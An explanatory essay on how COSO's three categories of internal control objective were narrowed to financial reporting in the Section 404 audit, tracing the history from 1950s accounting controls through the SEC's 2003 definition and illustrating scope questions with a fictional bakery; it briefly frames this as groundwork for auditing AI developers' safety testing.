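# How COSO's operations, reporting and compliance objectives were narrowed to financial reporting under Section 404, and what that means for auditing AI safety processes

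## COSO's three categories of control objective and the Section 404 audit

Internal control is the process by which a company's board, managers and staff gain reasonable assurance that the company is meeting its objectives. It includes specific checks, such as a second signature on large payments, as well as senior executives' attitude towards rules. *Internal Control* (1992), a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), provides the usual US definition and sorts a company's objectives into operations, financial reporting and compliance with law. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires larger companies listed in the US to have an independent accountant audit their internal control every year, but that audit covers only financial reporting. Anyone who wants to audit a different process in the same way, such as how an AI developer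 tests its models for dangerous abilities, must first choose an objective.

COSO grew out of a private inquiry into fraudulent accounting. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), recounts in *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003) that five accounting and finance bodies sponsored this inquiry, the Treadway Commission, which began work in 1985. In its 1987 report, the Commission urged the sponsors to combine the competing definitions of internal control into one. The accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand wrote the resulting framework. More than 40,000 copies of a draft went out for comment, and 211 letters came back.

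### The definition and the matrix

COSO defines internal control as "a process, effected by an entity's board of directors ...", whose purpose is "to provide reasonable assurance regarding the achievement of objectives" in the three categories. Reasonable assurance is deliberately less than certainty, because people misjudge and make mistakes, two employees can collude, a senior manager can override a control, and a company has to weigh the cost of each control against its benefit. Setting the objectives is management's job. COSO treats it as a precondition for internal control, on the ground that control has no meaning without an objective.

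Suppose a listed company called Harrow Bakeries makes bread at four plants and delivers it to supermarkets. One of its operations objectives is to throw away no more than 4 per cent of the loaves it bakes, so each evening the plant managers check the next day's baking plan against the orders. A financial reporting objective is to include only sales that took place in its published accounts, so a clerk matches every invoice to a signed delivery note before entering the sale. A compliance objective is to name allergens on its labels, as food law requires, so a supervisor compares each new label with the recipe before the product leaves the plant. The categories overlap, because the plant managers can also use the signed delivery notes that support the accounts to see which supermarkets got their bread late.

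COSO then lists what a company needs in order to meet objectives of any kind. The draft had nine components, and after complaints of redundancy the final text has five:

- control environment: the integrity and competence of the people, and the tone that the board and senior managers set;
- risk assessment: finding and analysing whatever could stop the company from meeting an objective;
- control activities: the policies and procedures that deal with those risks, such as approvals, reconciliations and the separation of duties;
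- information and communication: getting the right facts to the people who need them, including bad news to the top;
- monitoring: checking over time that the other four still work.

The three categories of objective are the columns of a matrix, the five components are its rows, and the company's units or activities are its third dimension. With four plants, Harrow would have sixty cells, and a reviewer could look at any one of them, such as control activities for compliance at a single plant. Each component applies to all three categories. For example, a chief executive who punishes people for reporting problems weakens the control environment for waste, for the accounts and for allergens.

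### When control counts as effective

COSO judges effectiveness separately for each category, so Harrow could have effective control over its accounts and ineffective control over its labels at the same time. For control in a category to be effective, all five components must be present and working for that category, although a strong control in one component can make up for a weak one in another. COSO acknowledges that the result is a subjective judgement of the process at a point in time.

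The standard for effective control also differs between the categories. For financial reporting, the board and management must have reasonable assurance that the company is preparing its published financial statements reliably. For compliance, they must have reasonable assurance that it is complying with applicable laws. For operations, they need reasonable assurance only that they "understand the extent to which the entity's operations objectives are being achieved". Harrow's control over operations can therefore be effective even if it throws away 9 per cent of its bread every month, as long as the board promptly receives an accurate figure. Its control over compliance would not be effective if the labels left out sesame every month.

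COSO applied a weaker standard to operations objectives because a company chooses them itself and may miss them due to bad weather, a change of government or a better competitor, even when everyone performed as intended. Outsiders largely set the requirements for reporting and compliance, and meeting them depends mostly on what the company's own people do. The distinction came partly from comment letters, in which some respondents objected that the draft seemed to require a company to achieve all its objectives before its control could count as effective. COSO responded with an explicit definition of effectiveness.

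The reasoning fits some objectives better than others. The accuracy of Harrow's allergen labels depends on what its suppliers say about their seeds and flour, while its waste depends a good deal on its own planning. When COSO revised its *Internal Control—Integrated Framework* in 2013, it kept the weaker standard for operations objectives that outside events can upset, but accepted that a company may have reasonable assurance of achieving an objective where such events are unlikely to matter much. The revised text contrasts an airline that wants 90 per cent of its flights to leave on time, which a hurricane can prevent, with a company that wants to service its equipment after every 500 hours of use, which is largely within the company's control. The same passage lists "maintaining safe operations" among the objectives that are not always within an organisation's control. A company can therefore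 have reasonable assurance that it will carry out a safety routine without having the same assurance that nothing will go wrong.

### What Section 404 requires

Section 404 gives managers and auditors separate duties. Subsection (a) requires a company's annual report to state that management is responsible for adequate internal control over financial reporting, and to include management's assessment of whether that control was effective at the end of the financial year. Subsection (b) requires the accounting firm that audits the company's accounts to "attest to, and report on" that assessment. An attestation is an independent accountant's signed conclusion about a subject, measured against stated criteria. Congress has since exempted smaller and newly listed companies from subsection (b). In May 2026 the SEC proposed a rule that, according to the law professor George Georgiev (2026), would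 make exemption the default for about 81 per cent of the domestic companies the agency analysed.

The SEC writes the rules that apply these provisions to companies. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created, sets the standards for auditors and inspects their work. The SEC must approve the PCAOB's standards.

The SEC's 2003 rules require management to assess "internal control over financial reporting" (ICFR), which excludes operations and nearly all of compliance. Management must state whether ICFR is effective, and cannot merely say that it has noticed nothing wrong. It must also name the framework it used, which must be a recognised one whose developers released it for public comment. The framework must be free from bias, allow reasonably consistent measurement, omit nothing that would change the conclusion, and be relevant to financial reporting.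 COSO's framework meets these requirements, but the SEC did not make it compulsory.

Under PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), the standard for these audits, the auditor uses the same framework as management. Although the statute refers to attesting to management's assessment, the auditor gives an opinion on the controls themselves. The auditor starts from the financial statements, identifies the accounts and disclosures that could be materially wrong, and asks what could go wrong in each. "Material" has the same meaning as in the audit of the accounts, roughly that an error is big enough to matter to someone relying on them. For Harrow's sales, the auditor would ask whether the recorded sales happened and whether the records include every sale. The auditor then selects the controls that address those risks and tests whether their design is sound and whether people operate them as designed.

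That method of selection limits the audit's scope in practice. The PCAOB does not require an auditor to test a control whose failure would create no reasonable possibility of a material misstatement. The auditor would almost certainly test the match between invoices and delivery notes, but probably not the nightly check on the baking plan, and could leave out a plant too small to affect the group's accounts. The audit covers one column of the matrix, and only as far as the accounts require. *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)*, which a PCAOB board member wrote in 2006, describes financial reporting as the "sole focus" of Section 404.

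In its 2013 revision, COSO kept the core definition and the five components but expanded "financial reporting" to "reporting", which includes non-financial and internal reports. Harrow's published carbon emissions figures would now come under a reporting objective, as would the monthly waste figures that its board relies on for assurance about operations. The Section 404 audit still covers neither, because the PCAOB's definition of ICFR is tied to financial statements prepared under generally accepted accounting principles, the US accounting rules, and to the notes that accompany them. The definition excludes even management's discussion and analysis, the part of the annual report in which executives explain the year's results. An auditor's report may therefore cite COSO's 2013 framework as its criteria but give an opinion on only part of one of the framework's three categories.

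### Material weakness

The result of the audit depends on whether the company has a material weakness. The PCAOB defines this as a deficiency, or combination of deficiencies, in ICFR that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will fail to prevent, or detect in time, a material misstatement in its annual or interim financial statements. The 2003 rules used an older definition from the accounting profession's standards, and the SEC (2007) later added a definition to its own rules. Examples in the board member's guide include a salesperson who earns commission on a sale, approves the loan that pays for it and reconciles the bank account; staff who know too little accounting to prepare the statements accurately; and a failure to reconcile important balances.

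If there is even one material weakness, management may not call the company's ICFR effective, and the auditor must give an adverse opinion, stating that the controls in scope were not effective. If the auditor finds none and the company has not restricted the work, the auditor gives a clean opinion. There is no intermediate grade for a company whose controls are mostly good. The auditor reports lesser faults to management or to the audit committee, the directors who oversee the company's financial reporting, but need not search for them.

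A material weakness depends on what errors could happen. If Harrow's clerk stopped matching invoices to delivery notes for the last two months of the year, and no other control would have caught a large error, the company may have a material weakness even if every recorded sale was genuine. The PCAOB also tells auditors that they cannot conclude a control works merely because they found no errors in the accounts, so they have to test the control directly.

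For the same reason, a company can have accurate accounts and an adverse opinion on its controls in the same year. The PCAOB guide explains that the auditor may have found errors that the company corrected before publishing, and that neither the auditor nor the company has to disclose this. A clean opinion on the annual accounts therefore gives outsiders little idea of how reliable the company's unaudited figures are, such as its quarterly results. The audit of controls provides some of that information.

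The opinion also applies only as of the last day of the financial year, and the auditor's evidence may cover less than the full twelve months. The auditor must warn in every report that controls can deteriorate afterwards, and that even effective ones may miss a misstatement.

The definition also concerns only errors in the financial statements. If Harrow's supervisor stopped checking labels, a customer with a sesame allergy could die, but that lapse would not in itself be a material weakness.

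## How the definition was narrowed from all objectives to financial reporting

The restriction to financial reporting is older than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In 1958 US accountants divided internal control into a part auditors had to examine and one they could usually ignore, and in 1977 Congress wrote the auditors' part into law. When the SEC defined ICFR in 2003, it reused a phrase a committee of accountants had drafted by 1970.

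### Accounting controls and administrative controls

Accountants wrote the early definitions of internal control to help auditors plan their work. Companies had grown too large for auditors to check every transaction at a reasonable cost, so auditors tested samples. They could test less where a company's controls were sound. A broader definition therefore gave auditors more controls to examine.

The American Institute of Accountants, the profession's national body, began with a narrow definition of internal control. David Hay (1993), in *Internal Control: How It Evolved in Four English-Speaking Countries*, quotes its 1936 definition of "internal check and control", which included only measures to protect cash and other assets and to check the clerical accuracy of bookkeeping. In 1948 the Institute's members approved auditing standards that required a "proper study and evaluation" of internal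 control.

A year later, the Institute's Committee on Auditing Procedure published a much broader definition in *Internal Control: Elements of a Coordinated System* (1949). Internal control now included all the methods a company used to safeguard its assets, check its accounting data, "promote operational efficiency, and encourage adherence to prescribed managerial policies". Harrow Bakeries' nightly check of the baking plan against the orders would have counted because it reduces waste. The label check would also have counted, as a managerial policy, although the Institute did not list legal compliance as a separate purpose.

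Taken together, the standard and the new definition obliged auditors to evaluate how their clients promoted efficiency. Hay infers from a 1952 survey of auditing firms that they did not do this in practice. In 1957 two critics argued that the definition caused misunderstanding about auditors' responsibilities and could increase their legal liability. The chairman of the committee that had written it defended it, but in 1958 the committee divided internal control in two:

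- Accounting controls dealt with the safeguarding of assets and the reliability of financial records. They included the approval of transactions, physical protection of assets, and keeping the people who maintained the records apart from the people who held the assets.
- Administrative controls dealt with operational efficiency and adherence to managerial policy. The SEC, looking back in 2002, gave the examples of statistical analyses, performance reports, training programmes and quality-control procedures.

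The auditor was "primarily concerned" with accounting controls and had to consider an administrative control only if it might have an important bearing on the financial records. Harrow's matching of invoices to delivery notes would have been an accounting control, while the baking plan and the label check would have been administrative.

Hay describes the 1958 statement as a return to the status quo, because members had accepted the duty to evaluate internal control when its definition was still narrow. That is a fair account of auditors' duties, but the 1949 definition itself stayed in force until 1988. For thirty years, internal control officially included efficiency, although auditors mostly left efficiency out of their study of it.

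### The 1970 draft

The 1958 wording was still open to interpretation. Stringer (1970), in *Conceptual Aspects of Internal Control Evaluation*, explained the committee's concerns at the annual meeting of the Institute, by then renamed the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). "Safeguarding of assets" could conceivably include any decision that might lose money, such as setting a price too low or paying for advertising that failed. "Reliability of the financial records" could mean records detailed enough for managers to set prices and compare divisions, which usually requires more detail than published accounts do.

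The committee rejected both readings. In its view, accounting control covered only losses from errors and irregularities, intentional or not, and the reliability of records for external reporting. Harrow's internal cost records for each type of loaf would therefore matter only as far as the published accounts depended on them.

It also proposed to redefine both kinds of control in terms of transactions. Administrative control would include the decisions that led management to authorise a transaction, and accounting control would cover what happened after that. If Harrow's managers chose to sell a loaf that cost $1.30 to make for $1.20, administrative control would cover whether that was a good decision, and accounting control would cover whether the clerk invoiced the supermarket at $1.20. Stringer acknowledged that some procedures would serve both purposes, but the committee was mainly interested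 in where accounting control ended.

The draft required reasonable assurance that staff execute transactions only as management has authorised, that they record them "as necessary" to prepare financial statements and keep track of assets, and that they compare the recorded assets with the actual ones at reasonable intervals. When the AICPA adopted the new definition in 1972, it added a fourth objective, that people have access to assets only with management's authorisation.

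Accountants disagreed about the effect. Hay reports that Mautz and Winjum suggested in 1981 that the AICPA had mainly intended to reduce the scope of internal control further, whereas Loebbecke suggested in 1975 that auditors would have to look at every control to find out whether it affected the financial statements. A later standard (AICPA, 1974) restated the official position that the auditor's study and evaluation covered accounting control but not administrative control.

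### The accounting half becomes law

Congress adopted the accountants' list after a bribery scandal. Investigations by the Watergate special prosecutor and the SEC found that more than 400 companies had made questionable or illegal payments, totalling over $300 million. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 prohibited bribes to foreign officials and required companies with securities registered with the SEC to maintain a system of "internal accounting controls" that met the four objectives. The Act stated those objectives in almost the same words as the 1972 standard.

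The Act thus turned a description of what auditors should study into a legal duty for companies. According to COSO, a key theme of the Act was that sound internal control would deter illegal payments, since a bribe is harder to hide when someone must authorise and record every payment. Congress did not enact the administrative half of that description, so the Act did not require controls over efficiency or over adherence to management's other policies.

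The Act also did not require companies to report on their controls, and the SEC twice proposed that they should. In 1979 it proposed that management give a yearly opinion on whether the company's accounting controls met the four objectives, and that an independent accountant examine the opinion. Many commenters objected that this amounted to a report on whether the company was obeying the 1977 Act. Others pointed to voluntary reporting already under way, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in 1980.

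The SEC again proposed requiring management reports on internal control in 1988, after the Treadway Commission had recommended them. To distance the new proposal from the Act, the SEC limited it to material matters and referred to a company's entire system of internal control. Even so, management would have described its responsibility only for controls "directly related to" reliable financial reporting. Most of the more than 180 comment letters supported the proposal, but the SEC never acted on it. The proposal contained the main elements of Section 404(a), a statement of responsibility and an assessment of effectiveness, fourteen years before Congress enacted them.

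### The end of the split in 1988

Also in 1988, the AICPA dropped the distinction between accounting and administrative controls. Its new standard referred to a single "internal control structure", made up of the control environment, the accounting system and control procedures. The standard defined this structure as the policies and procedures that provide reasonable assurance of achieving "specific entity objectives", which could be of any kind. The Treadway Commission had noted in 1987 that some fraudulent reporting involved transactions under management's direct control, outside the system of accounting controls. AICPA officials described the new standard as broadening the auditor's responsibility.

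Auditors now had to understand more kinds of control than before, including such things as the attitudes of senior managers, but the AICPA still limited them to policies and procedures relevant to the company's ability to "record, process, summarize, and report financial data". From then on, whether a control fell within the auditor's work depended on the objective it served, and a control no longer had to belong to one class or the other. Four years later, COSO also organised its framework by objective.

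### COSO's special-purpose definitions

Some commenters on COSO's draft wanted it to define internal control only as control over financial reporting. A few said the draft was inconsistent because its definition covered every objective, while its guidance on reports to outsiders covered only financial reporting. They also feared that the public would expect too much of a company's ability to achieve all its objectives. COSO kept the broad definition. It argued that a framework has to define the whole as well as the parts, that anyone who needs a narrower definition can derive it from the broad one, and that a definition limited to financial reporting would obscure the connections between the categories of objectives.

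An appendix to the framework shows how to derive what COSO calls a special-purpose definition. The writer takes the general definition, replaces the three categories with one specific objective, names different people if necessary, and adjusts the test of effectiveness to match. COSO works through three examples:

- For sales operations, the process belongs to the vice-president of sales and other staff, and the objectives are those in the year's sales budget. Control is effective if the vice-president has reasonable assurance of understanding how far the company is achieving them.
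- For published financial statements, the process belongs to the board, management and other staff. Control is effective if the board and management have reasonable assurance that the company is preparing those statements reliably.
- For government contracting, the same people are responsible. Control is effective if the board and management have reasonable assurance that the company is complying with the contracting rules.

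Each definition keeps its category's standard for effective control. Harrow could define internal control over allergen labelling the same way. The objective would be for labels to comply with food law, and control would be effective if the board and management had reasonable assurance that the labels complied.

COSO treated this kind of narrowing as normal. Independent auditors already examined only the controls that affected financial statements, and COSO said many other groups also had to narrow their focus to carry out their duties.

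COSO itself also narrowed the scope, in a separate volume of the 1992 framework, *Reporting to External Parties*. The volume gives guidance to companies that publish reports on their internal control, but it covers only controls over published financial statements, which relate to one of the framework's three objectives. Such reports had become more common since 1978, when, according to COSO, a commission set up by the AICPA recommended that management publish one alongside the accounts.

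### The auditing standards before the Act

The AICPA adopted COSO's definition in 1995. Its revised standard, AU 319, is available in the PCAOB's archive as *Consideration of Internal Control in a Financial Statement Audit*. The standard lists the same three categories but moves financial reporting to first place. Under it, the relevant controls are generally those over the preparation of financial statements for outsiders. The auditor ordinarily does not need to consider controls over compliance with health and safety regulations, over decisions about prices or research spending, or over an airline's flight schedules.

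The profession also had a standard for accountants a company hired specifically to examine its internal control, PCAOB's *AT Section 501*. The April 2002 revision, made a few months before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, already used the term "internal control over financial reporting", meaning the policies and procedures that affect a company's ability to initiate, record, process and report financial data consistently with its financial statements.

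### The wording of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Section 302 of the Act, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report, refers to "internal controls", while Section 404 refers to an "internal control structure and procedures for financial reporting". A reader could infer from this difference that Congress meant the officers to certify a wider range of controls than the auditor would examine.

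The SEC read Section 302 differently. In its August 2002 rules for the certificates, it created a separate term, "disclosure controls and procedures", for the systems that bring important information to the officers' attention. It kept "internal controls" elsewhere in the certificates and called it a pre-existing concept concerning a company's financial reporting and its control of its assets. The certificates offer some support for this reading, because officers must disclose weaknesses that could harm the company's ability to "record, process, summarize and report financial data", the AICPA's phrase from 1988.

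The wording of Section 404 also had a precedent. Under rules from 1993, US banks with assets of $500 million or more had to publish a yearly statement of management's responsibility for, as the SEC describes it, an adequate "internal control structure and procedures for financial reporting". Management also had to state its responsibility for complying with certain laws on safety and soundness. Section 404 uses the phrase about financial reporting but has no equivalent of the compliance requirement. This suggests that Congress left compliance out deliberately, since the earlier rules included it, but the wording alone cannot prove that.

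Section 103 of the Act requires the PCAOB to have auditors evaluate whether a company's internal control includes accurate records of its transactions and assets. They must also evaluate whether it provides reasonable assurance that the company records transactions as its financial statements require, and that money comes in and goes out only as management and the directors have authorised. Section 103 does not require them to evaluate efficiency or controls over compliance with other laws. Section 404 ties the auditor's attestation to the audit of the accounts by barring a separate engagement for it.

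### The SEC's 2002 proposal and the comments

In October 2002 the SEC proposed to define "internal controls and procedures for financial reporting" as controls that pertain to preparing fairly presented financial statements for external use. The proposal referred to the auditing standard AU 319, or any replacement the PCAOB might adopt, for the details. The SEC knew that AU 319 had taken its definition from COSO but considered the standard's version more formal and accessible.

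The wider set of proposals drew over 200 comment letters, and 25 of them addressed this definition. The SEC counted 11 in favour and 14 against. The objectors had different complaints:

- Two found the definition too complex and thought it would not end the confusion about what internal control meant.
- Several wanted the SEC to refer to COSO. AU 319 helps an auditor plan an audit of the accounts, they argued, but gives management no standard for deciding whether its controls are effective. The American Bar Association's committees thought the rules could not work well without one.
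- Several preferred the term "internal control over financial reporting", because auditors already used it.
- A few wanted a considerably broader definition, which would include objectives for corporate governance and for managing risk across the whole business.

Opinion was less divided than the count suggests. The AICPA, the Institute of Internal Auditors and Compass Bancshares are counted both among the 11 supporters and among those who asked for the new term. Most complaints were about the definition's clarity or usefulness, and only the last group asked for it to cover more than financial reporting.

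The SEC declined that request, mainly because it understood Section 404 to be about financial reporting. It accepted the new term, ICFR, and also applied it to the officers' certificates under Section 302, which had used the statute's unqualified "internal controls".

### The 2003 definition

The final rules define ICFR as a process to provide reasonable assurance about the reliability of financial reporting and the preparation of external financial statements under generally accepted accounting principles. The chief executive and chief financial officer design or supervise the process, and the board, management and other staff carry it out. It includes policies and procedures that:

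1. pertain to keeping records that accurately and fairly reflect, in reasonable detail, the company's transactions and what it does with its assets;
2. provide reasonable assurance that the company records transactions as necessary to prepare its financial statements, and receives and spends money only as management and the directors have authorised;
3. provide reasonable assurance that the company will prevent, or detect in time, any unauthorised acquisition, use or disposal of its assets that could materially affect the financial statements.

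The first two clauses come from Section 103. The SEC added the third to settle whether safeguarding assets was part of ICFR. The second clause's standard for recording transactions comes from the 1970 draft and reached Section 103 through the 1972 standard and the 1977 Act. The SEC described its definition as consistent with the internal accounting controls in the 1977 Act.

The SEC said its definition covers "the subset of internal controls addressed in the COSO Report" that concerns financial reporting objectives. It leaves out the parts of COSO's definition that deal with operations and compliance, except for compliance with laws "directly related to the preparation of financial statements", such as the SEC's own reporting requirements. Harrow's label check falls outside the SEC's definition because food labelling law is not directly related to preparing financial statements.

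| | COSO's general definition (1992) | COSO's special-purpose definition for financial statements (1992) | SEC's definition of ICFR (2003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Board, management and other staff | The same | The same, with the chief executive and chief financial officer designing or supervising the process |
| Objective | Operations, financial reporting and compliance | Reliable preparation of published financial statements | Reliable financial reporting, and external statements that follow accounting principles |
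| Compliance with law | All applicable laws and regulations | No separate objective | Only laws directly related to preparing financial statements |
| Required contents | None in the definition | None in the definition | The three clauses on records, transactions and assets |
| When control is effective | A separate test for each category | The board and management have reasonable assurance that preparation is reliable | No test in the definition; separate rules bar management from calling ICFR effective if there is a material weakness |

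When COSO narrowed its general definition to the special-purpose one, it changed only the objective and the test that goes with it. The SEC went further by giving two named officers responsibility for the design, specifying the accounting principles the statements must follow, and listing some of what the process must include. It also replaced COSO's test of how much assurance the board and management have with a rule about what kind of error the controls could let through.

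"Subset" is not quite accurate for the third clause. COSO's 1992 text placed the protection of assets against loss mainly under operations, and treated a fence around a company's inventory as an operations control that normally has no bearing on its financial statements. The SEC included part of asset protection in ICFR, so its definition covers some controls that COSO would have classified under operations.

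## Which operating and compliance controls still fall inside the audit

The SEC's definition covers only controls over financial reporting, but many controls serve more than one objective. A warehouse lock protects stock from theft, and it also affects whether the stock listed in the accounts is actually there. *Reporting to External Parties*, COSO's 1992 volume on published control reports, gives two rules for sorting such controls. A control built for operations or compliance comes into scope if it substitutes for a missing financial reporting control. But controls over an operating event do not come into scope merely because the company must record that event in its accounts.

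### Controls that replace a missing one

Suppose that Harrow Bakeries' plant managers track waste by comparing the number of loaves they baked each month with the number the company invoiced and the number they threw away. The comparison would also reveal invoices for bread that never existed and deliveries that nobody invoiced. As long as the clerk matches every invoice to a signed delivery note, the auditor can ignore the comparison. If the clerk stopped, the comparison might be the only control that would catch a large error in sales. It would then come into scope, even though the managers still used it only to track waste.

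The comparison would also have to be precise, because under the PCAOB's AS 2201 one control can make up for a deficiency in another only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material. Suppose Harrow sells $200 million of bread a year and the auditor considers an error of $2 million material. If the managers investigate every gap above 0.3 per cent, the errors they miss could add up to about $600,000 a year, well below the limit. If their waste figures are so rough that they accept gaps of 2 per cent, the errors could reach $4 million, and the comparison could not replace the clerk's work.

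The comparison relies on the waste figures, so the auditor would also need evidence that those figures are reliable. One operating control can therefore bring another into the audit. Even a precise comparison of loaves would miss a wrong price on an invoice, so Harrow would need a different control for prices.

Customer complaints are one of COSO's own examples. A company handles complaints mainly to keep its customers, but some customers will complain that they were overcharged. If nobody else checks the bills, these complaints may be how the company finds out that its sales figures are wrong. Complaints are less likely to reveal undercharging, since customers have less reason to report a bill that is too low.

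### Events that a company must record

COSO's second rule separates the controls over an event from the controls over how the company records it. Without this distinction, the audit would cover nearly all of a company's operations, because almost everything a company does eventually affects its accounts.

The quality of a supplier's goods is another of COSO's examples. Suppose a manufacturer sells 100,000 washing machines with a warranty, expects 2 per cent of them to fail, and pays $150 for each repair. Its accounts should include a $300,000 liability for expected repairs, called a warranty reserve. If a supplier then delivers poor motors and the failure rate rises to 6 per cent, the reserve should be $900,000. Inspecting the motors is an operations control. The financial reporting controls bring the new failure rate to the accountants and check their calculation. The accuracy of the accounts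 depends on these reporting controls, whether or not the inspectors catch the bad motors.

COSO's example of a new competitor works the same way. Suppose the manufacturer holds 10,000 dryers that cost it $80 each, but it can now sell them for only $65 each because a competitor offers a cheaper model. Accounting rules require the manufacturer to reduce the dryers' recorded value by $150,000. How well it watches and responds to competitors is a matter of operations. The audit covers whether the company notices, before it publishes its accounts, that the dryers are worth less than they cost.

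COSO's 1992 framework also describes a bank whose lending officers have good information about borrowers but approve loans by intuition instead. The bank's financial managers regularly review the loans and set aside enough for likely losses. COSO concludes that the bank has significant weaknesses in its control over operations but none in its control over financial reporting. It adds that the reporting controls may eventually help operations by showing senior managers that profits are falling. An auditor could still give this bank a clean opinion while it kept making bad loans.

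The accountants do need to hear in time about events outside financial reporting. *COSO proposals give real-world internal control examples* (Journal of Accountancy, 2012) describes an example from draft guidance that COSO published while revising its framework, in which a hurricane approaches one of a car manufacturer's suppliers. As part of financial reporting, the finance staff would work out how plant shutdowns could affect the accounts, including penalties in sales contracts and the insurance available to offset losses.

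The manufacturer's plan for keeping its plants running is outside the audit. The appendix on safeguarding in PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, the predecessor of AS 2201, excluded business continuity and contingency planning from ICFR on the grounds that such plans do not affect a company's current ability to record and report financial data.

### The honesty of senior managers

A chief executive's honesty affects all three objectives, unlike a label check, which a company can assign to one. A chief executive who would deceive a food inspector may also be willing to deceive an auditor, and has the power to override controls of every kind.

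AS 2201 therefore requires the auditor to evaluate the control environment at every company, including whether senior managers show sound integrity and ethical values and whether the board or audit committee oversees financial reporting properly. The auditor may have little evidence to work with because, as the PCAOB acknowledges, management's philosophy and operating style may not be documented. The auditor also depends on written statements from senior managers, including one that they have disclosed every control deficiency they found. If they refuse to provide these statements, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

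Fraud by senior managers is an indicator of a material weakness, whatever the amount. If Harrow's finance director charged the company $9,000 for a family holiday, the sum would be immaterial to accounts showing sales of $200 million. The auditor would still have to treat it as a sign that the company's controls might allow a material misstatement, because the finance director also approves the estimates in the accounts. A warehouse worker's theft of $9,000 of flour would not be such an indicator.

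The auditor also has to consider whether the company limits the pressure on managers to falsify results. A bonus scheme is normally an operating matter, but if Harrow's executives get a bonus only when sales grow by 10 per cent, they have a reason to invent sales. The auditor would therefore want to know how Harrow prevents this.

Suppose instead that the chief executive told plant managers to falsify their allergen checks. An auditor who found out would have good reason to doubt the chief executive's integrity, and therefore the control environment for financial reporting. But the audit does not include testing the allergen checks, so the auditor might never find out.

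### The dispute over safeguarding assets

Safeguarding assets against theft is harder to classify than supplier quality or honesty. It was a main purpose of accounting control until the AICPA's 1988 standard made it one of several types of control procedure, and COSO then put it mainly under operations.

COSO considered many kinds of losses, including theft, waste and bad business decisions, such as selling a product too cheaply, giving credit to customers who are unlikely to pay, or failing to keep important employees. If a law required a company to protect certain assets, doing so was a compliance objective. COSO assigned to financial reporting only the task of making sure that the accounts properly reflected any losses.

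The SEC quotes COSO's example of a fence around a company's inventory and a gatekeeper who checks that people have permission to move goods. Suppose Harrow has $5 million of flour, seeds and packaging in a warehouse, and thieves take $3 million of it in November. When staff count the stock at the end of December, they find $2 million. Harrow records a $3 million loss, so its annual accounts are accurate even though the fence failed to prevent the theft.

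The fence affects the accuracy of the accounts if nobody counts the stock. Some companies rely instead on running records of deliveries and withdrawals, especially for their quarterly accounts. Harrow's records would still show $5 million after a theft, because stolen stock is not recorded as a withdrawal. In that case, COSO classed the fence and the gatekeeper as financial reporting controls, along with the controls over the records.

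The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, objected to COSO's classification within weeks. GAO's *Comments on Treadway Commission's Report on Internal Controls* (30 October 1992) criticised COSO for leaving safeguarding out of financial reporting controls, and it also criticised several other features of the framework. The safeguarding objection had a legal basis, because two of the four objectives in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act concern access to assets and checks on them. A management report that followed COSO's guidance might not cover those duties fully.

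COSO responded with an addendum in May 1994. It maintained that its 1992 definition was still appropriate, but acknowledged that some readers of a company's report on internal control would reasonably expect it to cover theft. The addendum gave companies a way to include the safeguarding of assets in their reports, and separately defined control over unauthorised dealings in assets that could materially affect the financial statements. This control would be effective if the board and management had reasonable assurance that the company was preventing such dealings or detecting them in time.

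In 2003 the SEC put the addendum's wording into the third clause of its definition of ICFR, which made an optional provision mandatory. It noted that companies subject to Section 404 already had to comply with the 1977 Act.

The clause still left it unclear whether the audit covers controls against thefts that a company discovers and records. Harrow's loss of $3 million has a material effect on its financial statements, so controls against it seem to fall within the SEC's wording. But Harrow recorded the loss, so its accounts contain no misstatement, and a material weakness requires the possibility of one.

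The appendix to the PCAOB's earlier standard gives the example of a company that tags its inventory to prevent theft and counts it in time for its quarterly and annual accounts. If the tags fail but the count works, the company has no material weakness, because the count prevents a material misstatement even though it doesn't prevent theft. A material weakness in safeguarding assets exists only if none of the company's controls would effectively prevent or detect a material misstatement.

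AS 2201 leads to the same result through its definition of a material weakness, though it does not repeat the appendix. It also requires the auditor to identify controls over unauthorised use of assets that could result in a "material misstatement", which is narrower than the SEC's "material effect". The GAO's view therefore prevailed in the definition, while the audit works much as COSO proposed in 1992. The main practical difference is that management and the auditor must now consider theft explicitly.

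During the 2013 revision, some respondents asked COSO to make safeguarding a separate category of objective, and others said it belonged in every category. COSO kept it mainly under operations but accepted that it could also relate to reporting and compliance.

The SEC's clause covers only unauthorised acts, so losses from bad decisions, such as a choice by Harrow's managers to sell bread below cost, remain outside the audit. But if a salesperson gives a supermarket a 40 per cent discount when company policy allows only 10 per cent, the controls over that discount could be in scope because the salesperson lacked permission, whether or not the discount was a good idea.

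### Which laws count

ICFR covers compliance only with laws directly related to preparing financial statements, such as the SEC's own reporting rules. The SEC includes financial statements that a company prepares for regulators. It also cites, in a footnote, an auditing standard under which auditors consider compliance with laws that have a "direct and material effect" on the accounts.

Tax law directly affects the financial statements because it determines how much tax a company owes. If Harrow claims a deduction that the law does not allow, its tax expense is wrong even if the tax authority never notices. Harrow's controls over the tax calculation are therefore in scope.

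Worker safety law does not determine any figure in the accounts. If Harrow removes the guard from a dough mixer, it breaks the law, but its accounts are still correct. They need to change only if the breach has consequences such as an injury claim or a fine. Under COSO's second rule, the controls over estimating the claim are in scope, but inspecting the guards is not.

Controls over compliance with government contract rules can be in or out of scope. Suppose Harrow supplied bread to the army under a contract that paid its allowable costs plus a fee. The rules on which costs were allowable would determine its revenue, so it would be hard to exclude the controls over applying them from the audit. A rule in the same contract that the flour must come from American farms would not normally affect revenue, so controls over it would usually be out of scope.

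Compliance with environmental law is generally out of scope too, but environmental damage can create a liability that affects the financial statements. Suppose the fuel tank for Harrow's delivery trucks leaks, and cleaning up the soil will cost $5 million. Inspecting the tank is a compliance control. Telling the accountants about the leak and estimating the cost are financial reporting controls. AS 2201 supports this division because it directs auditors to look for accounts that could involve significant contingent liabilities, which are possible debts that depend on future events. Auditors also consider legal and regulatory matters the company knows about when they plan the audit.

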